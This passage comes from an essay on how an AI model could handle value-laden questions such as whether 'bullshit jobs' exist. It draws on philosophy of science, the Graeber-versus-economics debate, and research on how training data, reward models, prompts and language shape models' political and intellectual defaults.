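4. An adviser without special authority on a matter should leave it to the person who asked.
5. A model should therefore state the facts under each definition and let the user choose between them.

The second step relies on the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. As Alexandrova notes, the sociologist Max Weber, its most famous defender, emphasised that scholars' cultural and moral commitments influence what they choose to study. He wanted scholars to make those commitments explicit, but he objected when they presented their own evaluations as results of their research. In his view, a lecturer can tell students what a policy would cost and whether it would achieve its aim, but cannot claim a scholar's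 authority when telling them whether to want it.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between appraising and estimating makes this easier to apply. Appraising something means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing lives up to it, while estimating means only saying how far the thing has the features the ideal describes. For example, a vet can report that a dog has the low red-cell count typical of anaemia without discussing whether anaemia is bad. Alexandrova points out that making an appraisal conditional can turn it into an estimate, as in "If well-being means this, then happiness can reduce it."

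Applied to the hedge-fund manager, this method would produce an answer like the following, which is constructed for illustration:

> She thinks her job is worthwhile, so it isn't pointless if "pointless" means that the person doing the job thinks it is. But most of her profit comes at the expense of slower investors, so it probably is pointless if the word means that the job adds nothing after you subtract other people's losses. Those are claims about the facts. Which meaning to use is a question of values, which I'll leave to you.

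Graeber and The Economist's columnist could both accept this if they agreed on the facts about her trading. It is better than a bare "it depends" because it tells the user what the answer depends on and what follows in each case. Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends conditional statements of this kind against Alexandrova. He argues they prevent inattention, because the definition stays in view from the question to the conclusion. He also thinks they prevent imposition, because researchers who use them never claim their own definition is the best.

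### Which definitions to offer

Alexandrova objects that conditional statements only move the value judgement, because somebody still has to decide which definitions to put after the "if". She considers three ways of avoiding that decision. Researchers could adopt the community's own definition, but communities disagree among themselves. They could use every definition, but there are too many, since some traditions regard well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state. They could also leave the choice to moral philosophers or elected politicians.

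She rejects the last proposal partly because value judgements recur throughout a study. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness must next decide what makes happiness authentic, and then how to measure it. She also thinks researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard a child's attachment to its carers as crucial to well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

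Peters replies to each point. Researchers could use the definition most people in the community accept, or report how many people accept each one. They could also choose a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. If researchers have learned something about values, philosophers and politicians who did their job properly would take it into account. He adds that defining terms may not be part of science, in which case values could affect the definitions while the research that followed remained value-free.

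These replies are fairly convincing for a scientist who publishes one study among many, but less so for an assistant answering a question. A user who asks whether bullshit jobs exist partly wants to know what the phrase should cover, so the definitions are part of the answer even if they aren't part of science. An assistant also can't choose a definition on the grounds that it is new to research. It could use the most widely accepted definitions, and so follow a public rule instead of its own preference, but whoever adopted that rule would have decided that popularity matters more than, say, expert opinion.

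Alexandrova's point about orphans also bears on what a model should leave to the user. Facts can give people a reason to change definitions. If bullying makes useful jobs feel useless, as the research on alienation suggests, that is a reason to distrust the worker's verdict as a measure of usefulness. A model that lists four definitions and calls the choice "a question of values" would leave the user without that reason. It can avoid this by reporting the known weaknesses of each definition.

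### Whether the facts can be stated neutrally

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues against the idea that every answer has a separable factual part. His main example is the word "cruel". A historian can use it to describe a king whose cruelties provoked rebellions, and a parent can use it to criticise a child's teacher. Philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart often divide such a word into a description and an attitude, but Putnam objects that nobody can state the description without using "cruel" or a synonym.

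Putnam argues that "cruel" cannot be defined in purely descriptive terms as "causing deep suffering". Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person so that the talent comes to nothing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. "Suffering" is also partly evaluative, because it means more than pain. Putnam concludes that people can apply "cruel" with any discernment only if they can identify, at least in imagination, with the moral outlook behind it.

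"Pointless" is hard to treat the same way. The telemarketer's calls change which companies supply people's broadband, so "pointless" cannot mean "changes nothing". If it means "of no benefit to anyone", the word "benefit" still contains the value judgement. The definitions in the table have this problem too. "Loss to society" depends on a view of what a society can lose, and someone who thinks competition between lawyers protects the weak would not agree that the litigator adds nothing.

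R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers Putnam criticises, replied that nobody has to use the word "cruel", since one can say that somebody was caused to suffer deeply and add that there was nothing wrong in it. Hare is right that such words can be avoided. A model can describe the telemarketer's work without the word "pointless" by reporting how many calls he makes, how many contracts he sells and what his customers would otherwise have bought. But Putnam's argument shows that these facts don't settle whether the job is pointless, which is what the user asked, until somebody judges which of them matter.

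Philippa Foot challenged the separation of fact and value by arguing that some facts are enough to establish an evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If "bullshit" worked like this, a user who accepted the facts about a job would also have to accept the evaluation. The usual reply is that the argument fails for a word like "lewd", because people can agree that something is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it. Likewise, people can agree that nobody would miss a certain job and still not condemn it, perhaps because it supports a family.

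The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal made a related complaint that economists had long carried political recommendations inside terms that sounded technical, and he wanted them to state their value premises openly. Economists still make value judgments when choosing measures. Peters quotes the economist Wilfred Beckerman, who observes that inequality can be measured in several ways and that economists choose between them by judging which is more important. In the case of jobs, "value added" and "productive" sound neutral, but measures based on market prices are open to Graeber's objection about unequal wealth. Myrdal's complaint therefore applies to a model that presents an economist's measure as the facts and leaves only the remainder to the user, but not to one that identifies the measure it is using, which is close to what Myrdal recommended.

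### How much evidence is enough

Values can enter even when everyone agrees on a definition. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. The philosopher Heather Douglas has revived the argument, and Alexandrova illustrates it with a drug that may have side effects. If the suspected side effect is a heart attack, relatively little evidence may be enough to accept that the drug causes it, because overlooking it would be much worse than a false alarm.

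Suppose everyone agrees to call a job bullshit if society would lose little without it, and the evidence suggests, though not strongly, that some group of administrators has such jobs. If the model says so and is wrong, a curious reader loses little, but a minister about to abolish the posts could do serious damage, and a worker thinking of resigning could give up a good job. The same evidence might therefore justify telling the reader a plain "yes" but the minister only "perhaps".

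The standard reply, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave in 1956, is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A model could do the same and tell all three people that there is a 70% chance that society would lose little. This would remove much of the difficulty, but Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these advisers have to communicate their results in some form, and that for practical reasons they cannot do so without value judgements. Assistants are in a similar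 position, because most users want a few sentences, and a model has to choose between "may" and "probably" and decide which doubts are too small to mention.

Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace that evidence. By the same standard, a model should not believe a claim just because the claim suits its values. Hoping that telemarketing is useless, for example, is not a reason to believe that it is.

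### How far the separation works for bullshit jobs

Much of the dispute about bullshit jobs can be separated into questions of fact and value, as the proposal requires. Whether a worker thinks the job is pointless is a factual question, and so is how much of a hedge fund's profit comes from slower investors. Graeber and the columnist also disagree about a factual question, whether competition eliminates useless jobs. A model can report what the evidence supports on all three without deciding what makes work worthwhile.

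An assistant can also check whether the choice of definition makes any difference, which is one of Alexandrova's rules for handling mixed claims. She suggests that some measures of children's well-being hold up under all the main theories because they track conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to other people. None of the four jobs in the table gets the same verdict under every definition, but the telemarketer comes close. Only one definition spares him, and it spares every job that a well-informed employer is willing to pay for. Where the definitions conflict, Alexandrova wants researchers and the people affected to choose between them in public deliberation. That may suit a national statistics office, but an assistant in the middle of a conversation has to use a definition that somebody has already chosen.

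A model cannot fully separate fact from value in these claims, because every answer involves choices that depend on values. A short reply has room for only two or three definitions, so someone has to decide which to include and which to put first. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, a model could say "yes, by most definitions". That sounds neutral, but it gives every definition equal weight, which is itself a value judgement.

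## Why intellectual traditions answer differently

People usually learn their definition of pointless work from an intellectual tradition rather than choosing it from a list. They also learn the tradition's concepts, evidence and explanations, and who is expected to prove what. Two people with different traditions can therefore hear the same account of a job and reach opposite conclusions before either looks for more facts.

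Bruce, one of the workers who wrote to Graeber, was a fund accountant at a custodian bank, which holds shares and bonds for investors. He had never worked out what such banks were for and thought the whole industry was bullshit. A labour economist would probably think first of specialisation, take clients' fees as evidence that the bank does something for them, and conclude that Bruce sees only a small part of the process. Graeber trusted Bruce's account of his job, and attributed the job to the way financial firms take a cut each time they move money around. The economist would presume that the job is useful until someone shows that clients are paying for nothing, whereas Graeber would presume that it is useless until someone explains what it achieves.

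### The economist's case

Labour economists start from an employer's reasons for hiring. A firm gains from an extra worker only if the worker adds more to its income than to its costs, and a firm that keeps ignoring this should lose business to rivals that don't. Economists therefore tend to give more weight to what people pay for than to what they say about their work. On this view, a job that survives for years in a competitive industry probably does something useful, even if the person doing it can't see what.

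The Economist published a version of this argument in 2013, about a day and a half after Graeber's essay appeared, and Graeber quotes it at length in his book. It argued that goods, supply chains and financing had become much more complex, and that firms manage this complexity by dividing office work into small, specialised tasks. A clerk who checks one kind of form all day is like an assembly-line worker who attaches one part. Neither is close to the finished product, so the work can feel meaningless even though the product depends on it. If this is right, many people could sincerely report that their jobs are useless even in an economy with little waste.

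In *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism*, an interview with The Economist, Graeber (2018) argued that workers' accounts of their own jobs are more likely to understate than overstate how many jobs are pointless. If a job that seems pointless makes some hidden contribution, somebody will probably tell the worker, but nobody is likely to tell a contented employee that no one reads the reports they write.

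This assumes that managers know what each job is for and explain it, but one of Graeber's own witnesses gives a reason to doubt that. Simon, who had worked in risk management for several large banks, spent two years analysing one bank's payment processes and found that most people there didn't know why they were doing what they were doing. Some of those tasks may well have been useless, but people who don't know what a task is for can't reliably judge whether it has a purpose.

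### Two lawyers and a fixed prize

Even if firms rarely pay for work that doesn't benefit them, they may still pay for work that adds nothing to total wealth. Suppose two firms contest a prize of 1,000, such as a payment their contract leaves unclear. Without lawyers, each can expect 500. A lawyer costs 100, and if only one firm hires one, it can expect to win 750. The table shows what each firm has left after paying any fee.

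| | Firm B hires no lawyer | Firm B hires a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A hires no lawyer** | A 500, B 500 | A 250, B 650 |
| **Firm A hires a lawyer** | A 650, B 250 | A 400, B 400 |

If B has no lawyer, A gets 650 by hiring one and 500 otherwise. If B has a lawyer, A gets 400 by hiring one and 250 otherwise. The same is true for B, so each does better by hiring a lawyer, whatever the other does. Both hire one and get 400 each, when they could have had 500 each if neither had hired one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

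The 200 in fees goes to the lawyers, so society loses only what they would otherwise have done with their time. Neither firm has made a mistake, so an economist can hold that employers pay only for what benefits them and still answer "yes" to the question about bullshit jobs, as long as the phrase covers work with no net social product.

In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl set out and tested a general version of this game. In their model, a lawyer improves one side's expected result by *a* and costs *x*, and the dilemma arises whenever *a* is greater than *x*. In the example above, *a* is 250 and *x* is 100.

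Their main evidence came from New Jersey, where public employers and unions, mostly police unions, took wage disputes to an arbitrator who had to choose one side's final offer. In 814 cases between 1978 and 1995, employers won 41% of the time when neither side had a lawyer and 45% when both did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Employers won 71% of the time when only they had a lawyer and 19% when only the union did.

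Hiring a lawyer when the other side had none was also worth the money. A lawyer for either side moved the wage increase that arbitrators favoured by just over two percentage points. A permanent one-point increase was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, while legal fees were about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer, so a group of five to ten officers was enough to justify the cost to each side. Both sides had lawyers in 44% of cases during the first six years and in 67% during the last six.

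Ashenfelter and colleagues could not assign lawyers at random, so lawyers may have taken the stronger cases, although the estimates of a lawyer's effect allow for how ambitious the two offers were. They also consider ways lawyers might create value. Lawyers can talk clients out of unrealistic demands, and in the first six years employers with lawyers did make offers more than half a percentage point higher, but the effect then vanished. Results may become less erratic when both sides have lawyers, and in a dispute over several issues lawyers might find a deal that is better for everyone. If two lawyers could raise the prize in the example from 1,000 to 1,300, each firm would end up with 550, which would make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

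An economist can add that firms sign contracts with strangers partly because they expect courts to enforce them, and that rivals who try to outdo each other often cut prices or improve their products as well. These are good reasons to value courts and competition, but they don't show how many litigators are worth having, and neither does the premise that firms get something for their money.

Economists in the public choice tradition, which applies economic reasoning to politics and public institutions, readily accept that a profitable job can be wasteful. They call spending money or effort to get a larger share of existing wealth, as lobbyists often do, "rent-seeking". They usually explain that the rules make it worthwhile, so they want to change the rules. Ashenfelter and colleagues cite Gordon Tullock, a founder of the tradition, who argued in 1980 that Anglo-American trials, in which each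 side fights its own case, lead people to spend too much on lawyers. He preferred the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe and expected that adopting them would eliminate a sizeable part of the demand for lawyers. Some American union contracts make a similar change on a small scale by barring lawyers from the arbitration of certain grievances.

Graeber describes the same game when he writes that a company hires a top law firm because its rivals have one. He objects to a cruder argument, common among free-market enthusiasts, that government interference causes every pointless job in the private sector. He calls it circular because every real market has some regulation, which lets enthusiasts credit the market with whatever goes well and blame the government for the rest.

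He also cites figures from American universities, where the number of administrators and managers rose by 66% at public colleges and by 135% at private ones between 1975 and 2005. He would expect the reverse if government were responsible. This counts against the idea that public bodies are especially prone to hiring administrators. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because private colleges must follow many of the same rules, and the figures don't show what the new administrators did or how fast student numbers grew at each kind of college.

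### Control, retinues and appearances

For Marx, alienated workers control neither their work nor what they make, which belongs to the employer. A job can therefore be profitable but pointless to the person doing it, because it serves the employer's purpose. Marx argued in *Capital* that labour counts as productive under capitalism if it yields a profit for the owner, whatever it makes.

Graeber notes that orthodox Marxists, like libertarians, deny that the economy could be full of useless jobs, because they too expect capitalists to hire only workers who bring in a profit. Unlike libertarians, Marxists take the workers' unhappiness as evidence of who controls the work. The Marxist explanation fits labourers and cleaners well, and survey evidence on disrespectful bosses supports it. It fits less well for well-paid professionals who have plenty of freedom at work and still call their jobs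 useless.

Graeber concedes to the economists that under capitalism "in the classic sense", firms profit by making or maintaining things for less than customers pay, so hiring unnecessary workers makes no sense, and a firm that did so in a very competitive market would probably fail. But he thinks many large corporations now make much of their money from sources such as fees, interest and debt management, which depend more on legal rights than on production. He cites JPMorgan Chase, which reported in 2006 that about two-thirds of its profits came from fees and penalties.

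Graeber compares these corporations to feudal lords, who took a share of what peasants produced and spent part of it on followers. The followers displayed the lord's importance, and their positions rewarded allies and kept possible troublemakers content. He calls the modern version managerial feudalism. He told The Economist that a manager's prestige, and sometimes salary, depends on how many people work under him. Executives who cut jobs on the shop floor may therefore use some of the savings to hire more office staff.

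Simon's account of banking is among Graeber's best evidence. Simon wrote a program that solved a security problem and presented it to an executive and his 25 consultants. It would have done everything the consultants did by hand, at 5% of their cost, but the bank did not adopt it. Simon estimated that the bank didn't need 80% of its 60,000 staff, but that is one person's estimate, and it includes jobs that software could do. Such jobs may waste people's time, but they aren't pointless if somebody or something has to do the work.

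Another witness, Elliot, worked for an accountancy firm that a bank paid by the case to handle compensation for its customers. According to Elliot, the firm deliberately trained its staff badly so that they would make mistakes and the work would have to start again. Graeber sees this as dividing up loot, whereas an economist would probably see a badly written contract. Both accept that the firm earned more by working inefficiently, but they would look for different remedies.

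Economists have an explanation for Simon's executive too, since managers may spend the owners' money on their own prestige if the owners cannot watch them closely. Graeber would reply that vain and incompetent managers have always existed, so they cannot explain why pointless jobs became more common. He attributes the increase to the growth of finance and to a political culture where politicians of every party promise more jobs without asking what the jobs are for. However, repeated surveys have not found this increase, so part of what he is trying to explain may never have happened.

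Sociologists of organisations ask how a job affects an organisation's standing. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt departments and procedures because regulators, funders and professional bodies expect them, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation without them may look badly run and lose money or support. A compliance officer who does little to prevent misconduct can therefore still be important to the company's survival.

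Much of the testimony Graeber collected fits this account at least as well as it fits his own. Rupert, who worked at a bank in London, described a week of charity work for which managers wanted 90% of staff to volunteer. He said the bank put so much effort into it because awards for the best employers required charitable work, and an award would help it recruit. Irene checked whether a bank's clients were complying with regulations. Outside firms did the real checking and always approved the clients, so a quality board looked for typing errors in her paperwork, and staff spent hours in meetings arguing over which errors counted as failures.

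A sociologist of this school would ask what the work is supposed to be useful for before answering. Irene's job did little to catch criminals, but it helped the bank appear to check its clients. An economist might reply that the job is useful because a good reputation is worth paying for. The economist would again be counting whatever an employer willingly pays for as useful, even a false appearance of diligence. Graeber could accept that Irene's job was useful in that sense.

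### How much the author's name matters

Evidence can bring traditions closer only if people will accept it from outside their own tradition. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested how much an author's name affects whether economists agree with a statement. In an online survey, they asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with fifteen statements on a five-point scale. The statements came mainly from prominent mainstream economists and covered topics such as globalisation, intellectual property and the methods of economics.

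All the participants read the same statements, but the names they saw were assigned at random. Some saw no names. The rest saw each statement attributed to either a mainstream author or one further from the mainstream, such as Richard Wolff, a Marxist economist. Many of the attributions were therefore false, and the participants did not know this.

Agreement averaged about 3.6 when a statement carried a mainstream name, and was 0.26 points lower (0.22 of a standard deviation) when it carried a less mainstream one. Agreement fell on twelve of the fifteen statements. Yet 82% of the participants said at the end that people should reject a claim only because of its substance.

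Because the names were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that they changed the ratings. It is less clear whether the change was a bias, since an economist who is unsure about a statement may reasonably treat the author's reputation as a clue. Javdani and Chang reply that an author's reliability does not depend on the reader's politics, but the size of the effect did. It was 0.05 of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and 0.36 among those on the far right. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang 2019), an earlier version of the study, also reported that the names affected experts and non-experts on a topic similarly, although experts should need such clues less.

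These results make it unlikely that economists relied on reputation alone, but they don't rule out honest disagreement about whose work is reliable. Economists with different politics may have read different authors and learned to trust different ones. An author's name can also change how readers interpret a complicated statement. They might take a sentence about the failures of markets as support for a tax if a mainstream economist wrote it, and for public ownership if Marx did.

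Economists agreed least with statements shown without an author's name. Their agreement was 0.41 points lower than with a mainstream name, and also lower than with a less mainstream one. Even economists on the far right agreed with statements under less mainstream names at least as much as with unnamed ones. Javdani and Chang attribute the effect of removing names to authority bias, a tendency to believe prominent people. The economists who saw no names had also read a notice asking them to judge the content alone, which may have made them more critical.

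The experiment cannot show whether economists are more biased than anthropologists or sociologists, because only economists took part. It also doesn't show that the mainstream view of any topic is wrong. The researchers roughly estimate that about 15% of the economists they invited participated, and those who did may not be typical. The economists' own politics also affected their agreement with the statements more than the names attached to them did. When all the names were mainstream, economists on the far right agreed with the statements less than those on the far left did, by 0.6 of a standard deviation.

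Graeber's book and the article by Ashenfelter and colleagues both claim that firms hire lawyers because their opponents do. Some economists would probably accept this more readily from the article, and with good reason, since it tests the claim against hundreds of cases. But the experiment suggests that the authors' names would make some difference even if the evidence were the same.

### Which disagreements more evidence could shrink

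Some of the differences between the traditions are about what happens in workplaces. The table lists a finding that would count against each one.

| Tradition | Usual answer to "Do bullshit jobs exist?" | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour economics | Few, at least in competitive industries | Competitive firms keep staff for years after learning that they add nothing to income |
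| Public choice | Yes, where people compete for existing wealth | Spending on lawyers and lobbyists stays the same when the rules make it less profitable |
| Marxian theory | Many jobs feel pointless because workers don't control them | Workers who gain real control over useful jobs find them as pointless as before |
| Managerial feudalism | Yes, especially where profits come from fees and debts | Such firms have no more idle staff than manufacturers with close competitors |
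| Organisational sociology | It depends on the purpose, and many jobs exist for appearances | Organisations that nobody outside inspects have just as many people producing reports |

Researchers could look for all of these, and the results might change the minds of people who now disagree, but the studies would have to measure the right thing. Ashenfelter and colleagues mention several studies that offered lawyers to people at random, including one in which tenants who were offered a lawyer did better than tenants who weren't. Those studies show that a lawyer helps the client. To find out whether lawyers add anything in total, researchers would have to compare disputes in which both sides have lawyers with disputes in which neither does, and count the costs to everyone.

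Disagreement about what counts as evidence is harder to resolve. If a survey finds that most staff in a department think their work is pointless, Graeber will treat this as evidence about the department, while an economist may treat it as evidence about morale. They could make progress by agreeing on a test in advance, such as closing the department in some branches for six months and comparing the results. But they would first have to agree on which results to compare, because a closure that doesn't affect profits might still harm customers or staff.

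Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Graeber quotes an interview in which Barack Obama discussed replacing private health insurers with a single public one. Supporters of the change pointed to the money it would save on insurance and paperwork. Obama said that this money represented one, two or three million people's jobs, and asked where those people would work instead. Graeber took this as an admission that Obama was protecting useless jobs. Someone else could accept every figure and still think that a secure income for a million families is a good enough reason for the jobs to exist. A more accurate estimate of the savings would not resolve their disagreement about whether providing an income is enough to make a job worthwhile.

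## How training and prompting choose among traditions

A model that has learned from a wide range of text can usually answer the question about jobs as a labour economist would, as Graeber would or as a sociologist would. Its default depends on how readily it produces each kind of answer. A weighted average gives a simplified picture of this:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(t | question) × P(answer | question, t)

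Here *t* is an intellectual tradition, and Σ sums over all traditions. P(t | question) is the tradition's weight, the chance that the model answers the question from that tradition. P(answer | question, t) is the chance that it gives a particular answer if it answers from that tradition.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary models and the question "Do bullshit jobs exist?" All the numbers are invented.

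| Tradition | Chance of "yes" | Weight in model A | Contribution in A | Weight in model B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour economics | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Managerial feudalism (Graeber) | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Public choice | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.1 | 0.070 |
| Organisational sociology | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.1 | 0.060 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.490 | 1.0 | 0.365 |

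Both models describe each tradition in the same way, but model A answers "yes" 49% of the time and model B 36.5%, because B gives more weight to labour economics, which leans towards "no". In model A, labour economics has half the weight and the other three traditions all lean towards "yes", so its answers divide almost evenly.

Counting a model's answers doesn't show how much weight it gives each tradition. A third model might always answer as an organisational sociologist who says "yes" 49% of the time, and its answers would split just as model A's do. A tester would have to read the reasons each model gives to tell the two models apart.

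The formula also assumes that each answer comes from a single tradition, which is often false. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they may try several approaches as they do so. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary assistants on 8,262 problems. After allowing for length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 switched perspective in its working 21 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The problems came from standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and science, so the result doesn't show how often models switch perspective on disputed questions. But if a model sets an economist's argument against a sociologist's before it replies, its answer doesn't come from a single *t*.

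The formula also omits documents that a model looks up. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and reports that models answered differently when they could retrieve such articles. An assistant that searches the web for "bullshit jobs" and finds The Economist's review first may likewise follow the review, even if its training alone would have led to a different answer.

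### The text a model learns from

Other things being equal, a tradition that contributes more text to pretraining will probably get more weight in the model's answers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining collection, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The researchers also compared positions in the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

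Only OLMo 3 had post-training data available to examine. These data contained a smaller share of political documents than the pretraining data, but those documents were more imbalanced, at 6.28 to one in the examples of good answers. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on each issue, so in this case post-training mostly strengthened positions established in pretraining.

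Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations don't establish a cause. The pretraining collections also had an average agreement of 0.96 with one another, so a model's positions would probably match a collection it wasn't trained on about as well as they match its own. Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether it affects a model's answers.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) made three versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, by continuing its pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents. The first set was news articles that the government had scripted, the second was other state-controlled news matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was random web pages. Each version then had the same standard post-training in English.

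After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents had some effect, but the scripted articles had the largest. Since the matched news had a smaller effect, just any Chinese reporting of the same events probably wouldn't have done as much. The experiment used one small model and added the documents at the end of pretraining, so the effect in a commercial model could be larger or smaller.

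Waight and colleagues also searched the Chinese part of an open training collection for text that closely matched state-coordinated media. They found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied so much of the material. Copying may also give some intellectual traditions more weight in training. An essay reposted by hundreds of websites could count for more than a journal article behind a paywall, even if specialists think the article is better.

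### Raters, reward models and written rules

Post-training then raises the probability of answers that score well. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this training aims at:

P(answer after training) = P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

The reward is the answer's score, β controls how strongly the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the raters' preferences make the exponential term twice as large for "no" as for "yes". Model A's chance of "yes" falls from 0.49 to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 2 × 0.51), or 0.32. Model B's falls from 0.365 to 0.22. The same ratings move both models towards "no", but the models still differ because they started with different probabilities.

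This example assumes that both models receive the same scores, but in practice the scores may differ too. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's preferences. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one based on Llama gave its highest to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

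Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings, and the difference appeared again. A base model can therefore influence the default twice, through its initial answers and through the scores meant to correct them. The effect on longer answers is less certain, since a one-word reply is very different from an argument about why firms hire lawyers.

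A model's answers also depend on whose ratings it is trained on. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings.

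Their method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. If six in ten raters preferred the economist's reply to the question about jobs and four preferred Graeber's, a majority vote would record only a preference for the economist. But Ali and colleagues measured tone, not opinions about the economy, so it is uncertain how far a panel of anthropologists would move a model's answer about jobs.

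Some developers also train models to follow written rules, which may be part of a behaviour specification. Ali and colleagues criticise one such method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for fixing the principles in advance and so bypassing disagreement among people. A rule such as "present the main schools of thought" would change the weights in the formula. The rule "do not give a verdict" would make a plain "yes" less likely under every tradition.

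To isolate the effect of a rule, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model identically except for that rule. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Christian and colleagues did this. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant isn't enough, because that measures the effect of all of post-training together. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that even training models on tasks such as summarising and answering questions changed their scores on a political questionnaire. So if a model's opinions change after it learns a specification, the wording of the specification may not be the reason.

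### The system prompt, the language and the words

A company can also change how much weight a model gives each tradition without retraining it, by editing the system prompt. A single edit can affect every conversation on a product. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that prompts changed the questionnaire scores significantly, whereas the settings that control sampling randomness did not. According to Waight and colleagues, xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software for its chatbot Grok had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

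The language of the question can have a similar effect. In a blinded test described on their study's web page, Waight and colleagues had nine people compare commercial models' answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more conservative answers on sensitive topics in Polish than in Swedish.

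A natural explanation is that a model asked a question in Polish gives more weight to views common in Polish text. The developer's nationality seems to matter less. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. The models' answers followed the Chinese state's framing in 15.98% of trials in Chinese and 5.85% in English, and the difference was similar for Chinese and non-Chinese models.

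But the explanation doesn't fit every case. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested regional versions of Gemma on Russian disinformation and found that changing the language changed the answers, though not always towards the politics associated with a model's main training language. These studies covered governments and social attitudes, so it would be a guess to say that a question about jobs gets a more sociological answer in French than in English.

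Word choice within one language could have the same effect. "Bullshit jobs" appears mostly in Graeber's writing and in arguments about it, while "low-productivity employment" sounds like an economist's report, so each phrase should make the corresponding kind of answer more probable. But the phrases also differ in meaning. A hand-weaver produces far less per hour than a factory worker and may still make cloth that people want. If a model is asked whether hand-weaving is a bullshit job and then whether it is low-productivity employment, "no" and "yes" could both be correct. A fair test would put the same definition in both questions and change only the label.

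*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how political framing and short biographies of the user affect models' answers. The user's stated ideology affected every model's answers more than any other biographical detail did, and the models tended to mimic it. The effect of the framing varied more between models and topics than between the three countries studied. If the same happens with questions about jobs, a user who mentions being a socialist may get an answer closer to Graeber's than a user who mentions running a hedge fund, even though neither has asked for a particular viewpoint.

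### Personas and their limits

A persona prompt such as "You are a labour economist" openly steers a model to draw mostly on one tradition for the rest of the conversation. A user's biography may do the same by accident. The prompt affects a finished assistant much as the opening of a business column affects a base model.

Models don't always express an assigned persona consistently. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics, and checked whether the models expressed each persona in survey answers, essays, social media posts and chats. Its measure of inconsistency runs from 0, when every response shows the same trait, to 1, when the responses are evenly divided. In the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, happy and sad personas scored 0.07, occupations 0.23 and political positions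 0.40. In chats, the models' consistency was not statistically significantly higher for assigned traits than for unassigned ones.

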